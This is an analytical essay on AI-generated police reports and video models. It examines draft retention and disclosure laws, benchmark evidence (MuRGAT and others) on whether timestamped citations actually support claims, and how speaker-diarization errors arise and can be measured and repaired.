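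### Whether a draft changes what an officer remembers

Critics argue that reading a draft can damage the memory that makes the officer a good reviewer. Stanley points out that the footage and the officer's memory are separate pieces of evidence. If software writes the report from the footage and the officer then reads it, the officer may absorb details they never noticed and forget some that the camera missed. The report then adds little to the footage, but readers may take it as independent confirmation.

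This matters especially when the legality of a search depends on what the officer knew at the time. Stanley gives the example of an officer who searches someone without good reason. The microphone picks up a remark that would have justified the search, but the officer didn't hear it. If the remark appears in the draft, the recording could support every claim in the report, and the report would still mislead a court about why the officer acted.

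Writing a report also helps an officer remember the incident. Adams argues that people will recall less a year later if they review reports instead of writing them. Stanley cites law professor Andrew Ferguson's point that having to write down the reasons for a stop or a search reminds officers of the legal limits on their power.

*Reducing the Impact of AI-Generated Misinformation on Memory and Perception* reports an experiment in which 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false information. The false information impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they perceived it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Two safeguards, actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage, largely reduced these effects.

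That is a good reply to the critics, although it has limits. The participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was there may remember it better. But an officer may also have handled several other calls before reviewing the draft.

The reply also conflicts with Stanley's advice that officers should give their own account before they see any video. To resolve this, an officer could first record what they remember, then read the draft, then check it against the footage. The department would keep the first account unchanged so a court could see what the officer remembered without help.

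Stanley and Adams both suggest starting the report from the officer's own account. Stanley would have officers dictate it, let software transcribe and tidy it, and keep the audio. Adams would have them start with notes or dictation, let a model turn these into prose, and then edit every sentence. Draft One can already write a report from dictation alone if a department allows it, but Axon doesn't store the dictation, which is the part Stanley most wants to keep.

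### Keeping the drafts

The other main criticism is that nobody can audit the review if the draft disappears. When the EFF investigated Draft One in 2025, the software deleted each draft as soon as the officer closed the window. A report might present "yeah" as a confession when the speaker only meant that they were listening. *Axon's Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency* (2025), Techdirt's reprint of the investigation, explains that without the draft, a defense lawyer can't tell whether the model or the officer made the mistake, and a police chief can't tell how often officers correct such mistakes.

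Ferguson (2025) notes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official record of an incident, so there may be no later check to catch an error the officer misses.

Axon deleted the drafts deliberately. Stanley quotes an executive who told prosecutors, "we don't store the original draft, and that's by design", because storing it would create "disclosure headaches". US prosecutors must give the defense any evidence they hold that suggests a defendant may be innocent, and Stanley thinks this could include a draft.

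Another Axon representative compared the software to a word processor, whose users don't have to save every version. The EFF replies that text typed in a word processor comes from one person, while a Draft One report combines the work of Axon's software and an officer. The EFF has the better argument, because the defense needs to know when a draft records a denial but the signed report records an admission.

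Two states have since passed laws on AI-assisted police reports. According to the EFF, Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any report written wholly or partly by generative AI, and requires officers to certify that they checked it for accuracy. California's SB 524, which the governor signed on October 10, 2025, goes further. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires police agencies to have a policy under which each AI-assisted report names the program used and states that AI wrote it wholly or partly. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement. The law also applies to software that turns an officer's dictation into a report.

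The disclosure rule lets police departments find their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette couldn't pick out theirs when the EFF requested them, because department policy didn't require a disclosure. In Palm Beach County, Florida, a records manager found such reports by searching for "Draft One".

Axon has added a way to keep original drafts, which its guide dates to December 2025. It is available only in the United States and is off by default. The law and the software cover some parts of the process but not others:

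| What an auditor might want | Required by California law? | Kept by Axon? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's first draft | Yes, for as long as the report | Optional |
| Who used the software, and on which recordings | Yes | Yes |
| The officer's typed or dictated notes | No | No |
| Each version as the officer edits it | No | No |
| The moment in the recording behind each sentence | No | The guide describes no such link |

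Keeping the first draft is a big improvement because a lawyer can compare it with the signed report and see every change that was kept. If a false claim is in both, the officer missed it or chose to leave it, but if it is only in the signed report, it was added after the model had finished.

The missing notes make some errors hard to trace, though. California defines a first draft as one produced "solely by artificial intelligence", but Draft One's model may already have worked the officer's notes into it. A false claim in the first draft could therefore come from the transcript, the model or the officer. Storing the notes would be easy and would make the source clear in many of these cases.

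A saved draft also doesn't show how the officer checked it. California doesn't require officers to play the recording before they sign, and an unchanged sentence looks the same whether the officer replayed the recording or skimmed the text. Software could log which passages the officer played and when. A court could then see whether the officer had checked a disputed sentence against the recording or relied only on memory.

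## Whether a cited timestamp shows that a claim is supported

A cited timestamp lets an officer who doubts a sentence in a draft check it against the recording without searching for the right moment. People disagree about how much the timestamp itself proves. Some developers treat it as evidence that the recording supports the claim, as Keita and colleagues did with OmniEye's test answers.

Sceptics argue that a timestamp is itself generated and can be wrong like the rest of the text. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, Kumar (2026) writes that a citation "is decorative unless it is verified". In Kumar's test, a small model generated a timestamped claim that the car in a cartoon was blue, but the cartoon has no car. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello call citations to videos a "trust signal" because they make an answer look accountable even though few readers will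 check them.

The practical question is how often the cited span supports the claim, since that determines whether anyone can safely skip the check.

### How MuRGAT scores citations

Wan and colleagues built a benchmark called MuRGAT (Multimodal Reasoning with Grounded Attribution) to measure whether the segments a model cites support its claims. The model is given a video and a multiple-choice question about it, and must answer and explain its reasoning. Each sentence that describes something observable must cite a channel and time, such as "(audio, 0:42–0:46)". Other models then evaluate the response in three steps. They set aside sentences that describe nothing observable and split the cited sentences into claims. A verifier that can process images and sound then judges whether the cited segments together fully support each claim, and whether each segment supports it alone.

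Coverage is the share of observable sentences with a citation, recall is the share of claims that their cited spans fully support, and precision is the share of claim–citation pairs that are relevant. F1 combines precision and recall in the usual way, and the final score scales it by coverage:

MuRGAT score = coverage × F1

Suppose a narrative has five observable sentences, four of which have citations. Those four sentences contain six claims, and the cited spans fully support four of the claims. Some claims have more than one citation, so there are eight claim–citation pairs, five of which are relevant.

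| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4 ÷ 5 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 4 ÷ 6 | 0.67 |
| Precision | 5 ÷ 8 | 0.63 |
| F1 | 2 × 0.625 × 0.667 ÷ (0.625 + 0.667) | 0.65 |
| MuRGAT score | 0.80 × 0.65 | 0.52 |

The sentence without a citation may be true, and the recording may support the two failed claims elsewhere, so a score of 0.52 doesn't mean that half the narrative is false.

The score does not distinguish a wrong timestamp from a false claim, as the invented inspection shows. All four claims have one citation each, so coverage is 1. Only the citation for the closed valve supports its claim, so precision, recall and the final score are all 0.25. The wrong time on claim 4, the manager's request for a written report, lowers the score as much as the false statement in claim 1 that the engineer signed off the pump, although claim 4 needs a new timestamp and claim 1 needs new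 text. Claim 1's citation fails the test but is still useful, because anyone who plays it will hear the engineer say "I did not sign off the pump".

Precision can also be misleading when a claim depends on two remarks. For example, "Repairs cannot begin before Thursday" needs both the remark about waiting for a part and the one about when the part arrives. Neither remark supports the claim alone, so a verifier that checks them separately could mark both as irrelevant.

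### What the models scored

Wan and colleagues used 100 questions from each of two datasets. WorldSense mostly tests whether a model recognizes what it sees and hears, while Video-MMMU requires reasoning about professional videos with graphs and figures. The table gives MuRGAT scores out of 100 for the five models that accept both images and sound. In one condition, the model cited as it wrote. In the other, called *post hoc attribution*, it added citations after writing the answer.

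| Model | WorldSense, citing while writing | WorldSense, post hoc | Video-MMMU, citing while writing | Video-MMMU, post hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1 | 60.8 | 41.5 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.4 | 69.2 | 56.9 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.7 | 65.2 | 41.8 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 29.0 | 45.4 | 9.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 31.3 | 56.3 | 4.8 | 12.8 |

The best grounding scores in this comparison were 69.2 on WorldSense and 56.9 on Video-MMMU. On Video-MMMU, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both answered 86.0% of the questions correctly when they cited as they wrote, but their grounding scores were 41.8 and 56.9. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the citations are good.

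The breakdown doesn't really support Wan and colleagues' suggestion that the stronger model answers from what it already knows and invents citations to match. Gemini 3 Pro's main fault was leaving citations out. It cited only 63.4% of its observable sentences, compared with 88.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, but its F1 was slightly higher (67.3 against 64.5). For both models, the cited spans fully supported only about 71% of the claims in cited sentences.

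Models that accept images but not sound also cited the audio, which made up as much as 31.6% of one model's citations. On WorldSense, the verifier accepted 58.5% of the audio citations from one of these models, Qwen3-VL-Instruct. A model may infer from the images that someone is speaking and what they are saying. Using post hoc attribution, Qwen3-VL-Instruct scored 69.4 on WorldSense, just above the best model that accepts sound, although it answered only half the questions correctly. It could score well by describing the images and citing them.

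More reasoning didn't reliably help. Gemini 3 Flash's WorldSense score fell from 69.7 at the lowest reasoning setting to 64.4 at the highest, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 45.6 to 51.7.

*Program-aided generation* improved grounding. The model first writes a plan of small operations, such as finding an event, describing a segment and combining the descriptions. Software then runs the plan and checks that the evidence supports each result. With Gemini 3 Flash on WorldSense, four versions raised the MuRGAT score by an average of 9.6 points over citing while writing, but lowered answer accuracy by 7.4 points. Compared with post hoc attribution, they raised the score by only 4.8 points on average and lowered accuracy by 8.2. Versions in which the model searched for an event did better than those in which it wrote the timestamp itself, which agrees with Yılbırt and colleagues' finding on municipal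 meetings.

The lower accuracy may matter less for a narrative, which doesn't have to answer a multiple-choice question. But Wan and colleagues think the method can find the right evidence and still combine it incorrectly, and writing a police report requires doing both steps correctly.

All these models date from 2025. The nearest evidence on newer models, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max, comes from *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026). Each model had to choose the better of two answers about a 100-hour collection of videos, where the answers differed in how serious their visual errors were. The best model chose correctly 75.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People agreed with the intended choice in 93.0% of a sample of 152 pairs. The task tests judging rather than citing, so these results don't update the MuRGAT scores. Locating evidence still appears difficult,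 though, because the best search method found the right segments only 37.9% of the time.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

Post hoc attribution improved the WorldSense score of all five models that could process sound. Most of the gain came from adding missing citations. Gemini 3 Pro's coverage, for example, rose from 78.3% to 97.0%, while its F1 rose only from 64.9 to 67.1. A second look at the video can also reveal evidence for details that the model mentioned without a source, such as a woman's blue overalls.

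On Video-MMMU, post hoc attribution lowered the scores of all three Gemini models. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 fell from 64.5 to 47.2. The Qwen models scored higher with it, but mainly because they had cited so little while writing. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct's coverage rose from 34.6% to 95.1%, but its F1 fell from 21.8 to 17.9.

The decline occurs because some statements have no source in the video. A model may deduce a result from its knowledge of physics and then be told to add a timestamp to any factual claim that lacks one. No moment in the video shows the deduction, so the model cites something that looks related, such as a title frame or a general diagram. In one example from Wan and colleagues, a model writes that a circuit has reached steady state and the current is 2 amps, citing an oscilloscope reading at 3:45. The post hoc version adds three more citations to the sentence, including one to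 the opening frames for the words "the circuit".

Narratives also contain inferences. If a model writes "The manager was under pressure to restart the pump", the sentence may be based on several remarks or on nothing. Requiring a timestamp would make it look like an observation. A better rule lets the model mark the sentence as an inference and list the claims it relies on, so that a reviewer can check those claims and decide whether the inference follows.

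Experiments on text gave similar results. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with post hoc attribution on four datasets, using an eight-billion-parameter model for nearly all the methods. On FEVER, a dataset for checking individual claims, citing while writing had 94% correctness but cited only 27% of the known correct sources. Post hoc attribution had 75% correctness and cited 74% of those sources. Saxena and colleagues recommend post hoc attribution for most high-stakes uses and citing while writing for strict claim verification.

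A police report is high-stakes and also needs strict verification, so that advice doesn't settle which approach to use. Slobodkin and colleagues and Guan use a third approach, selecting the spans before writing. In the experiments on video and text described here, a model that cites while writing composes a sentence and its citation together, and can get either wrong. For a narrative, selecting the spans first and then running a separate check seems safer than relying on either kind of citation alone.

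### How far to trust the metric

The MuRGAT score depends on a model's judgment of whether each citation supports its claim. Wan and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human labels for 80 responses to 20 questions. The correlations, where 1 is perfect, were:

| Measure | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.97 |
| Citation precision | 0.65 |
| Citation recall | 0.59 |
| MuRGAT score | 0.86 |

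Coverage is the easiest to measure, because once a model has picked out the observable sentences, software only has to check whether each has a citation. This probably explains much of the high correlation for the combined score. Recall is the most relevant to the question in dispute, but it has the lowest correlation, 0.59. Automatic recall therefore accounts for only about a third of the variation in human recall (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

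The verifier is also far from perfect. On 917 test examples, the best version reached an F1 of 73.1, and the cheaper version that Wan and colleagues used reached 72.9. Their human annotators agreed with each other on 86.1% of these judgments. The researchers later judged 50 of the verifier's decisions themselves and agreed with 47. The other three involved unclear boundaries between segments.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash on Video-MMMU, the verifier accepted 77.7% of visual citations but only 40.5% of audio citations. The model may cite audio less accurately, or the verifier may make more mistakes when checking those citations. *OmniHallu* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unsupported claims, found persistent weaknesses in checking claims about time and sound, so the verifier could account for at least some of the gap.

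Scores also vary a lot with the questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 16.3 on ten Video-MMMU questions using human labels, and 41.8 on 100 others using the automatic metric. But on the responses that people had labelled, the metric ranked the four models in the same order as the human labels did. The metric is a reasonable way to choose between systems, but a defense lawyer can't use it to determine whether a particular citation is sound.

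### How wide the cited span should be

A citation to the whole recording includes the evidence for every supported claim, but it saves the reader no time. If claim 4 cited 00:00–40:00 instead of 05:10, it would pass a test of support, but a reader would still have to search for the manager's request.

MuRGAT's formulas don't penalize citing a longer stretch of the recording than a claim needs. Precision penalizes many irrelevant citations, but it counts citations rather than seconds. If every sentence in a narrative had one citation to the full recording, the narrative could get full marks for coverage, and its precision and recall would both equal the share of claims that the recording supports. MiRAGE has the same limitation because it scores citations to whole videos.

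A cited span can also be so narrow that a supported claim fails the check. In one example that Wan and colleagues examined, a singer introduces a song in a remark that lasts about a second and a half. Gemini 2.5 Flash cited 0:06–0:07 for the remark and passed, while Gemini 3 Pro cited only 0:06 and failed because the words continue past that point. A listener who started at 0:06 would have heard the whole remark, so a fairer check would include a few seconds on either side of the cited span.

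Each reference answer that Islam and Song generated for their benchmark draws on two segments of video and has to cite between 1.0 and 7.5 minutes of each. They still had another model check the claims, noting that cited spans don't always support them.

The best limit on citation length depends on how much audio a reviewer has time to play. If a narrative has 200 claims, ten-second citations add up to about 33 minutes if none overlap. Two-minute citations add up to six hours and 40 minutes, which is longer than a four-hour recording. Developers should therefore report the average length of their citations alongside the share that support their claims.

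### What temporal overlap can and can't show

Temporal overlap does penalize width, but it compares times and not meanings, and it requires someone to have marked the true span already.

Many benchmarks count a predicted span as correct when its overlap with the marked span, measured as the time they share divided by the total time they cover, is at least 0.5. This rule can reject a helpful citation and accept a misleading one. If the evidence lasts eight seconds, a 20-second citation that contains all of it scores 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4, and fails. An eight-second citation that starts two seconds late scores 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6, and passes, even if the two seconds it misses contain the word "not".

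The rule also rewards a model for learning how long annotators usually make their spans. In *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the center of every span that one model predicted but set each length to eight seconds, which raised the share of correct answers from 41.7% to 67.8%. They also showed models videos in which every frame was black. A small model gave a time span for 12% of questions about these videos, and training it on 2,400 annotated timestamps raised that to 78%.

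To find out whether a model relies on the event it cites, Jin and colleagues hid the frames showing the event and measured how far the model's confidence in the correct time span fell. They then hid the same number of frames elsewhere in the video:

evidence dependence = fall in confidence with the event hidden − fall in confidence with other frames hidden

Subtracting the second figure matters because some models become less confident whenever anything is missing. Six models trained for accuracy were 9 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the model they started from, but none relied measurably more on the event. Training directly on the difference between the two figures increased reliance on the event in all five base models tested. These were small models locating single events, so the numbers may not apply to large models writing narratives, though hiding the evidence would still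 be a good way to test them.

*ASSEMBLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule for answers about long videos. An answer counts as grounded if it is correct and at least half of its citations overlap the marked evidence by any amount. A correct answer with a single 60-second citation that shared only two seconds with the marked evidence would pass, even if those two seconds missed the important part. Wu and colleagues write that the measure shows alignment in time rather than entailment.

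A claim can match its cited span and still be wrong about when the event happened. Kumar asked what happens at the very beginning and end of the cartoon. The system often retrieved frames from elsewhere, and the verifier accepted six of the seven resulting claims because they matched those frames. If a narrative said "The manager asked for a written report at the start of the inspection" and cited 35:40, a verifier given only the clip could make the same mistake. It needs the clip's timestamp as well as its content.

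### Timestamped summaries and source sentences

Research on narratives raises the same concerns as research on answers to questions. *LVSum* (Patel, Ozyildirim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, tests models on summarizing 72 videos that average 16 minutes. Each summary is a list of time spans with short descriptions, and the spans should total no more than 15% of the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's spans covered about 12%, Claude Opus 4.5's about 30%, and Qwen3-VL's about 56%, which would save a reviewer little time.

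Patel and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate, from 1 to 5, whether each description matched its span. Human summaries scored 3.88 and a baseline of randomly chosen spans scored 3.91, so this rating is weak evidence that a span was the right one to choose. Gemini's own summaries scored highest, at 4.32, which may partly reflect a model's tendency to rate its own output higher.

One of their examples comes from a cartoon in which a record hits Eustace's windshield while he is driving. Qwen3-VL's summary describes the dog, Courage, finding the record about a minute later. The cited span doesn't show this, but a reader who knew the story only roughly might accept the match because the record, the characters and the general plot are correct.

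B, Conroy and colleagues (2025), in *Where did you get that?*, studied post hoc attribution for intelligence analysts, who can't report anything without knowing its source. The work was done in 2023 and used GPT-3.5 on written documents. Software looked for the source sentences behind each sentence of a summary, and analysts judged whether those sources supported it. Offering three source sentences instead of one improved support, but the extra sentences were sometimes about a related subject or contradicted the summary. Citing a longer stretch of a recording would probably involve the same trade-off.

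Summaries were easier to trace when GPT-3.5 paraphrased sentences that other software had extracted. On news articles, analysts found contradictions in 5.6% of their judgments of these summaries, compared with 13.3% when GPT-3.5 summarized the documents directly. This modestly supports selecting evidence before writing, though the comparison was somewhat uneven because the analysts saw most of the short extract behind each paraphrase.

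Many of the contradictions came from the link rather than the summary. The software had linked to a sentence about the right subject but from a different time, when the facts were different. The same problem is likely with recordings, because conditions can change during a recording. The annotators also disagreed widely. For one set of summaries, one marked 16 contradictions, another marked three and the last marked none. "Supported" needs a precise definition before anyone can measure how often citations support their claims.

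### What would settle the dispute

A reader who checks claim 4 by playing the recording at 05:10 hears no request for a report and may conclude that the request was made up. The reader should search the rest of the recording before deleting the claim. A useful study would record the result of that search separately from the result at the cited time.

Such a study would use current models and recordings that last for hours. Annotators who hadn't seen the models' verdicts would play each cited span with a few seconds on either side, then look elsewhere in the recording if they found no support there. The study would report how long the citations were and how often the annotators disagreed. The researchers could also move some citations to random parts of the same recording. If a verifier accepted many of those, its approval of the real citations would be weak evidence that they supported their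 claims.

The study should also test how timestamps affect reviewers. One group would check narratives without timestamps, another would have correct timestamps, and a third would have some that point to the wrong place. All the narratives would contain the same false claims. If reviewers with timestamps played more of the recording and caught more errors, timestamps would be worth including even when some were wrong. If they accepted timestamped claims without playing the recording, the sceptics would be right that timestamps increase trust but not accuracy.

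Skipping the check would be justified only if the cited spans supported nearly every claim. If they supported 99%, a 200-claim report would still contain about two claims that their citations didn't support. At about 71%, the rate the two Gemini 3 models achieved on Video-MMMU, it would contain about 58.

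## Whether words are attributed to the right speaker

Claim 2 of the invented inspection has the right timestamp and words, but it is false because it attributes the manager's remark to the engineer. A reader who plays the cited moment will hear someone say that the pump could run anyway, but they can't tell that it's the manager unless they know the voices.

People disagree about whether software can fix speaker misattribution. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) proposes having a language model correct speaker labels from the context of the conversation. The same model could work out who is an officer, a civilian or a witness, and write the incident report. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that language models can smooth over misheard words but cannot resolve speaker misattribution in later processing. A repair based on what sounds plausible could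 also hide the error, because a reviewer has no reason to replay a line that reads naturally.

### How software works out who is speaking

*DiaDem* (2026) summarizes the three main steps of traditional diarization. First, a model finds the stretches that contain speech. Another model then converts each stretch into a *voice embedding*, a vector that should be close to the vectors of other stretches in the same voice. Finally, clustering groups nearby vectors and gives each group a label such as "Speaker 1", rather than the speaker's name.

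Software often has to estimate how many people are speaking. It splits one person into two if the estimate is too high and merges two people into one if it is too low. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Who Said What to Who They Are* that a voice can sound different when the speaker moves to another room or a television is on. Such changes happen constantly in recordings from an officer's camera.

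Simple clustering gives each stretch of audio one speaker label, so it fails when people talk over each other. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews two competitions, CHiME-7 and CHiME-8, in which teams transcribed conversations recorded by distant microphones. Overlapping speech took up between 14% and 30% of the test recordings. One of the organizers' own systems handles overlap with a model that predicts, for each five-second window, when each of up to three people is speaking. It then uses voice embeddings to match speakers across windows. Overlap still causes many errors. In one test in *Speech Language Models for Full-Meeting Speaker Diarization* (2026), the error rate was 13.11% overall but 4.39% where only one person was speaking.

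The labels then have to be joined to the transcript. Chen and colleagues give each word the label of the segment in which it starts, so a slightly misplaced boundary can assign a word to the wrong speaker. Kumar, Paturi and colleagues (2025) note in *SEAL* that errors are especially common where the speaker changes and where people talk over each other. Ordinary speech recognition can transcribe only one person's words at a time, so even perfect diarization can't assign every overlapping word to the right speaker.

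### Measuring speaker errors

*Diarization error rate* (DER) measures errors by time:

DER = (missed speech + false speech + speech given to the wrong speaker) ÷ total speech

A second measure, *cpWER* (concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate), counts words. It joins together everything each person said, matches the software's speakers to the real ones in whichever way gives the fewest errors, and calculates:

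cpWER = (substituted words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose the engineer says "I did not sign off the pump", and the manager says "It can run anyway" and "Send me a written report". These 16 words take eight seconds to say at half a second per word, and the transcript has every word right.

| Speaker labels | Ordinary word error rate | DER | cpWER | Words under the wrong name |
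|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "It can run anyway" goes to the engineer | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| The two names are swapped throughout | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, cpWER counts each of the four words twice, once as missing from the manager's speech and once as added to the engineer's. In the third row, both speaker measures are zero because swapping the speakers' labels doesn't affect them. That makes sense for labels like "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", but a system could get a perfect score and still put every word in a police report under the wrong name.

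*Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* addresses part of this problem by requiring one fixed match between labels and people across a set of recordings. This catches systems that give the same person different labels in different recordings. The researchers' own product had the lowest average error, 47.13%, and the next best system had 54.75%. The tests included noisy meetings and dinner parties recorded with a single distant microphone, so cleaner recordings should give better results. These error rates are still discouraging for anyone who wants to combine several recordings in one narrative.

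*Sequence-to-Sequence Refinement for EEND-VC Diarization with a Shared Encoder* (2026) reports that its best system averages 11.90% on DER, the more forgiving measure, across many kinds of recording. DER figures are hard to compare because researchers exclude different parts of the audio from scoring. Chen and colleagues, for example, ignore a quarter of a second around each boundary, and some studies leave out overlapping speech.

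### Three ways to get claim 2 wrong

The error in claim 2 could have entered at any of three points, and the transcript looks the same for two of them.

| Cause of the error | Line in the transcript | Check against the transcript | Check against the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diarization grouped the manager's remark with the engineer's speech | "Engineer: It can run anyway" | Accepts the claim | Can catch the error by comparing the voice with the engineer's other lines |
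| Diarization was right, but software named the manager's voice "Engineer" | "Engineer: It can run anyway" | Accepts the claim | Needs a face, an introduction or a known sample of the engineer's voice |
| The labels were right, but the language model confused the speakers | "Manager: It can run anyway" | Rejects the claim | Can reject the claim if it knows which voice is the manager's |

A better text verifier wouldn't catch the diarization error, because the false claim matches the transcript. The verifier might detect a naming error if someone addresses "the engineer" by the manager's name, but many conversations contain no such clue.

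A verifier that receives only the five seconds of audio around the remark can confirm the words, but it can't identify an unfamiliar voice. To check the speaker, it also needs other samples of both voices and something that connects each voice to a person.

### Repairing labels with a language model

Chen and colleagues tested a method for correcting speaker labels with a language model on ten recordings of home healthcare visits, averaging 25 minutes. For each stretch of speech, their system finds the ten stretches that sound most similar. If most of those have a different label, it uses a language model to identify the likely speaker from the lines before and after. If the model gives an answer with high confidence, that answer counts as one of three votes, alongside the original label and the one suggested by similar voices. Separately, the model reads the whole transcript, gives each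 speaker a role or name, and merges labels when it has very high confidence that they belong to one person.

They also tried the repair on office meetings, where the results were less consistent:

| Recordings | Repair | DER before | DER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home visits | Their method with GPT-4.1 | 23.05% | 16.19% |
| Home visits | DiarizationLM, an earlier language-model method | 23.05% | 41.47% |
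| Office meetings | Their method with GPT-4.1 | 18.92% | 18.37% |
| Office meetings | Their method with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model | 18.92% | 20.69% |

The meeting figures are for Pyannote, the more accurate of the two diarizers tried on the meetings. In the repaired transcript of the home visits, speech attributed to the wrong speaker fell from 9.60% to 2.84%, but missed speech rose from 7.20% to 9.23%.

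Most of the gain came from merging labels when diarization had split one person into two, and much of the rest came from rerunning speech recognition where it and the diarizer disagreed. Reassigning individual lines helped very little, and when the researchers let GPT-4.1 decide every doubtful line, speaker confusion rose slightly, from 8.24% to 8.47%. Claim 2 needs an individual line reassigned, but both the engineer and the manager could plausibly say "It can run anyway", and the context may point to the wrong speaker.

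Kumar and colleagues found a similar weakness with telephone calls. They trained a small language model to correct speaker labels from the text alone, and measured how much speaker errors added to cpWER before and after correction. On one collection of calls, the correction reduced the added error from 3.72 to 2.71 percentage points. On the test sets of two other collections, the added error rose from 5.41 to 5.71 points and from 3.87 to 4.66.

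The researchers then told the model how confident the diarizer was about each word, using the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They also restricted the model's output so that it could change speaker labels but not words, which prevents it from inventing dialogue. The paper reports that this full version, called SEAL, cut speaker errors by 24% to 43%. But the gain depended on how the researchers laid out the transcript, and the layout that usually worked best cut errors by only about 13% on one test set.

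The claim that no language model can resolve speaker misattribution is therefore too strong. But these results favor repairs that use evidence from the audio and give little support to fixing individual lines from context alone. A system that makes such repairs should keep the original label and mark the line as changed. A reviewer could then replay the few lines where the language model's label differed from the diarizer's, which would address much of the worry about hidden errors.

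### Using faces as well as voices

Video can connect a voice to a visible person. In *DiaCap*, Ji, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a model that transcribes each utterance and gives its start and end times and a description of the speaker, such as "a man in a blue shirt". They trained it on about 225,000 short clips and then on 2,900 harder ones that people had corrected. It matched Gemini 4 Argon at identifying speakers and was more accurate at timing, placing both ends of an utterance within 0.3 seconds of the true times for 76.59% of matched utterances, compared with 42.76% for Gemini.

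The researchers chose the harder clips from three situations: several faces are visible while one person talks, the speaker's mouth is blurred or hidden, or the speaker appears only after starting to talk. All three are common in police footage. The officer wearing the camera is also usually out of view, so a model has to identify them by voice. Ji and colleagues report that accuracy held up on videos lasting about a minute, but in a four-hour recording the model must also recognize people who leave and return.

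*HumanOmni-Speaker* (2026) argues that existing tests let models guess the speaker from visual cues without matching voices to faces, and that models often sample too few frames to follow lip movements. OmniEye, the police search system, examines one frame a second, which may be enough to show who is in the room but not whose lips moved during a short "yes".

### Letting the speakers correct it

The people in a conversation know who said what, so a system can ask them to correct its attributions. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this during a meeting. Each participant first records a few seconds of speech. The system then displays short running summaries, and anyone who notices an error can say something like "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa." A language model finds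 the words in question and reassigns them to Rosa. If that stretch of speech is long enough, the system also stores it as another sample of Rosa's voice.

On 16 recorded meetings, DER fell from 36.32% to 24.70%, and the share of speech given to the wrong speaker fell from 22.05% to 10.43%. The breakdown shows where the gain came from:

| Version | DER | Speech given to the wrong speaker |
|---|---|---|
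| Original system | 36.32% | 22.05% |
| Software splits segments that mix several speakers | 31.60% | 17.33% |
| The same, with corrections to the transcript only | 31.94% | 17.67% |
| The same, with corrections and new voice samples | 24.70% | 10.43% |

Correcting the transcript alone gave a slightly worse result than splitting the segments. The corrections helped mainly by giving the system better voice samples for the rest of the meeting.

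Correcting the speaker of one line can leave a nearby line under the wrong name. In one example, a speaker said "I can explain it", someone else asked whether the code had notes, and the first speaker replied. The software had attributed all of this to one person. After the passage was split and corrected, "I can explain it" was under the right name, but the reply was still under the wrong one.

The feedback in these tests came from a language model that could see the true transcript. When the researchers checked a sample of its corrections, 78.9% were accurate. The only live test was a pilot in which three of the paper's authors used a simpler version of the system. They made 13 corrections, four of which the system failed to detect, and spent about 8% of the session time on them.

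This approach suits meetings and perhaps medical consultations. It fits police encounters poorly, because a suspect can't be expected to interrupt to correct the record and people may have reasons to dispute who said something. An officer could still provide voice samples in advance, which would help separate the officer's words from everyone else's.

### Speaker errors in summaries

Cornell and colleagues tested how much transcription and speaker errors affect meeting summaries. They used competition entries, which were transcripts of office meetings lasting about six minutes. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash summarize each transcript in about 200 words and told it to state who said what. GPT-4o then rated the summaries against the correct transcript for coherence, consistency, relevance and fluency. The researchers repeated the process eight times for each transcript to reduce the effect of chance.

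The entries' error rates ranged from about 11% to 70% on a version of cpWER that also requires words to appear at roughly the right time. But most differences between their summary scores were too small to be meaningful. Cornell and colleagues suggest that language models are very good at recovering from transcription errors.

They also damaged correct transcripts on purpose. Deleting half the words clearly lowered the scores, and so did deleting half the words and shuffling the speakers. They don't list shuffling the speakers alone among the conditions that clearly lowered them, although it gave an error rate of 114%. (The rate can exceed 100% because each misattributed word counts twice.)

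Gemini is unlikely to have worked out the right speakers from randomly assigned labels. Many summaries probably credited people with things they hadn't said, with little effect on the ratings. The consistency rating, which should be the most sensitive to this, had a correlation of −0.54 with the error rate across the competition entries, so it accounted for about 29% of the variation in that rate. A good summary score is therefore weak evidence that a police report or a set of minutes names the right speakers.

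The experiment also left out naming errors. Before generating the summaries, the researchers matched each system's labels to the real speakers in whichever way gave the fewest errors. This made the comparison fair, but a deployed system doesn't have the correct speaker labels to match against.

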